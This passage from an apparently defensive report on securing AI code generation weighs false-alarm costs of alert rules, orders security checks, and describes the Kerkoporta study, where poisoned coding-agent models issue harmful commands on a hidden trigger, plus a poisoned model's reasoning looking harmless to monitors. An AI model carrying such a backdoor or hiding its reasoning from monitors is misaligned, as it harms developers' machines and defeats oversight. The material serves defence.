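Suppose a team accepts 1,000 completions a day, and 50 of them contain a vulnerability. As before, the analyzer misses 20% of these and the reviewer misses 10%. The analyzer also flags 1.4% of sound completions, the rate implied by the tests of CodeShield's detector. The reviewer flags 15% of sound completions, the lowest rate among the general models that Dahiya and colleagues tested.

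| Rule for raising an alert | False alarms a day | Vulnerable completions caught, independent misses | Caught if the misses overlap fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyzer flags it | 13 | 40 | 40 |
| Reviewer flags it | 143 | 45 | 45 |
| Either flags it | 154 | 49 | 45 |
| Both flag it | 2 | 36 | 40 |

The false alarm figures assume that the two checks make independent mistakes on sound code. If a developer needs five minutes to dismiss each false alarm, dismissing them all takes almost 13 hours a day under the "either" rule and 10 minutes under the "both" rule. But the "both" rule lets through 10 to 14 vulnerable completions a day, compared with one to five under the "either" rule.

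Planted payloads may be a tiny part of this work. At the earlier rate of one payload in 10,000 completions, the team would encounter one every ten days and, under the "either" rule, dismiss about 1,500 false alarms in between. The workload is justified only because the same alerts also catch ordinary vulnerabilities.

A team can apply the stricter "either" rule only to security-sensitive code. Suppose 10% of completions handle passwords, encryption, database queries, web pages or system commands. Using the "either" rule for those and the "both" rule for the rest would produce about 17 false alarms a day, or an hour and a half of work. The real number would probably be higher, since false alarms tend to concentrate in security-sensitive code. Most of the payloads described so far would fall under the stricter rule.

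### An order for the checks

Fast checks should run first because they handle the most code and can stop a payload before a developer builds on it. Slower checks can wait until a change is complete.

| Check | Time | Reason for its place | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern filter before display | Under a second | Removes plain payloads before anyone relies on them | Misses flaws that depend on other files |
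| Static analysis after acceptance | Seconds | Uses the surrounding file while the developer still remembers the task | Interrupts the developer |
| Full static analysis and LLM review at the pull request | Minutes | Can follow data through the repository and recognize some disguises | Model fees and most of the false alarms |
| Security tests in an isolated environment | Minutes | Check behaviour, so disguise matters less | People have to write and maintain the tests |
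| Fuzzing | Hours, often overnight | Reaches inputs that nobody thought to test | Computing time, and results that need investigation |
| Human review of alerts and sensitive changes | Minutes to hours | Can decide whether risky-looking behaviour is intended | Takes time from the people best able to judge security |

Code that passes an early check should still go through the later ones. Otherwise, the later checks will miss whatever the early one missed, as CodeShield's fuller analysis does. The main exception is a check meant to confirm alerts, as under the "both" rule above.

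The filter should also have a low limit on automatic retries, and an allow-list can replace the filter for a few sensitive operations. The AI reviewer that checks the pull request should use a different base model from the one that wrote the code. Comparing completions from two models adds about 30% to generation time if it works like CleanGen, so a team might do this only for security-sensitive functions.

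Human review comes last, and the reviewer should get a specific question, such as whether this page should ever display unescaped input, rather than a general request to look over the whole change. In the experiments above, developers who judged code by whether it worked accepted the payloads. A specific question directs the reviewer's attention to something they can't determine by checking that the program works.

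### When the payload is a command

This order assumes that the danger begins when somebody merges or runs the generated code. A coding agent can cause harm earlier because it runs commands on the developer's computer while it works.

*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study from Northeastern University and Microsoft, poisoned two open models so that a trigger in the material an agent reads makes it issue a harmful command. The agent's software then runs the command like any other. In up to 96.2% of triggered trials, the command ran and had its intended effect. The smaller model performed about as well as before on one test of ordinary coding and better on another, while the larger one remained several points below its original scores.

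Scanning the code before a merge is too late to stop such a command, because the agent may have deleted files or given an attacker access before it opens a pull request. In some versions of the attack, the agent also completes the original task normally, so the proposed change can be sound.

The defence has to act before the command runs. Syros and colleagues recommend checking where a model came from, testing it in the agent software that will use it, running it in a sandbox (an environment isolated from the rest of the computer), and giving it access only to the tools it needs. Software can also inspect each command before execution, but it may miss a harmful action that takes an unfamiliar form. A sandbox limits the damage even when that inspection fails.

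The models' written reasoning may also reveal an attack. In these experiments, the poisoned models were trained to mention the trigger before issuing the command. Without that training, the attack almost never worked on unfamiliar projects. A monitor could check the reasoning for such mentions, but Syros and colleagues cite other work in which a poisoned model's reasoning appeared harmless.

If the weights are available, a team can also examine the model before giving it any access. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor made by editing fewer than ten neurons and reports that agents running on frontier models can identify the anomalous edits.
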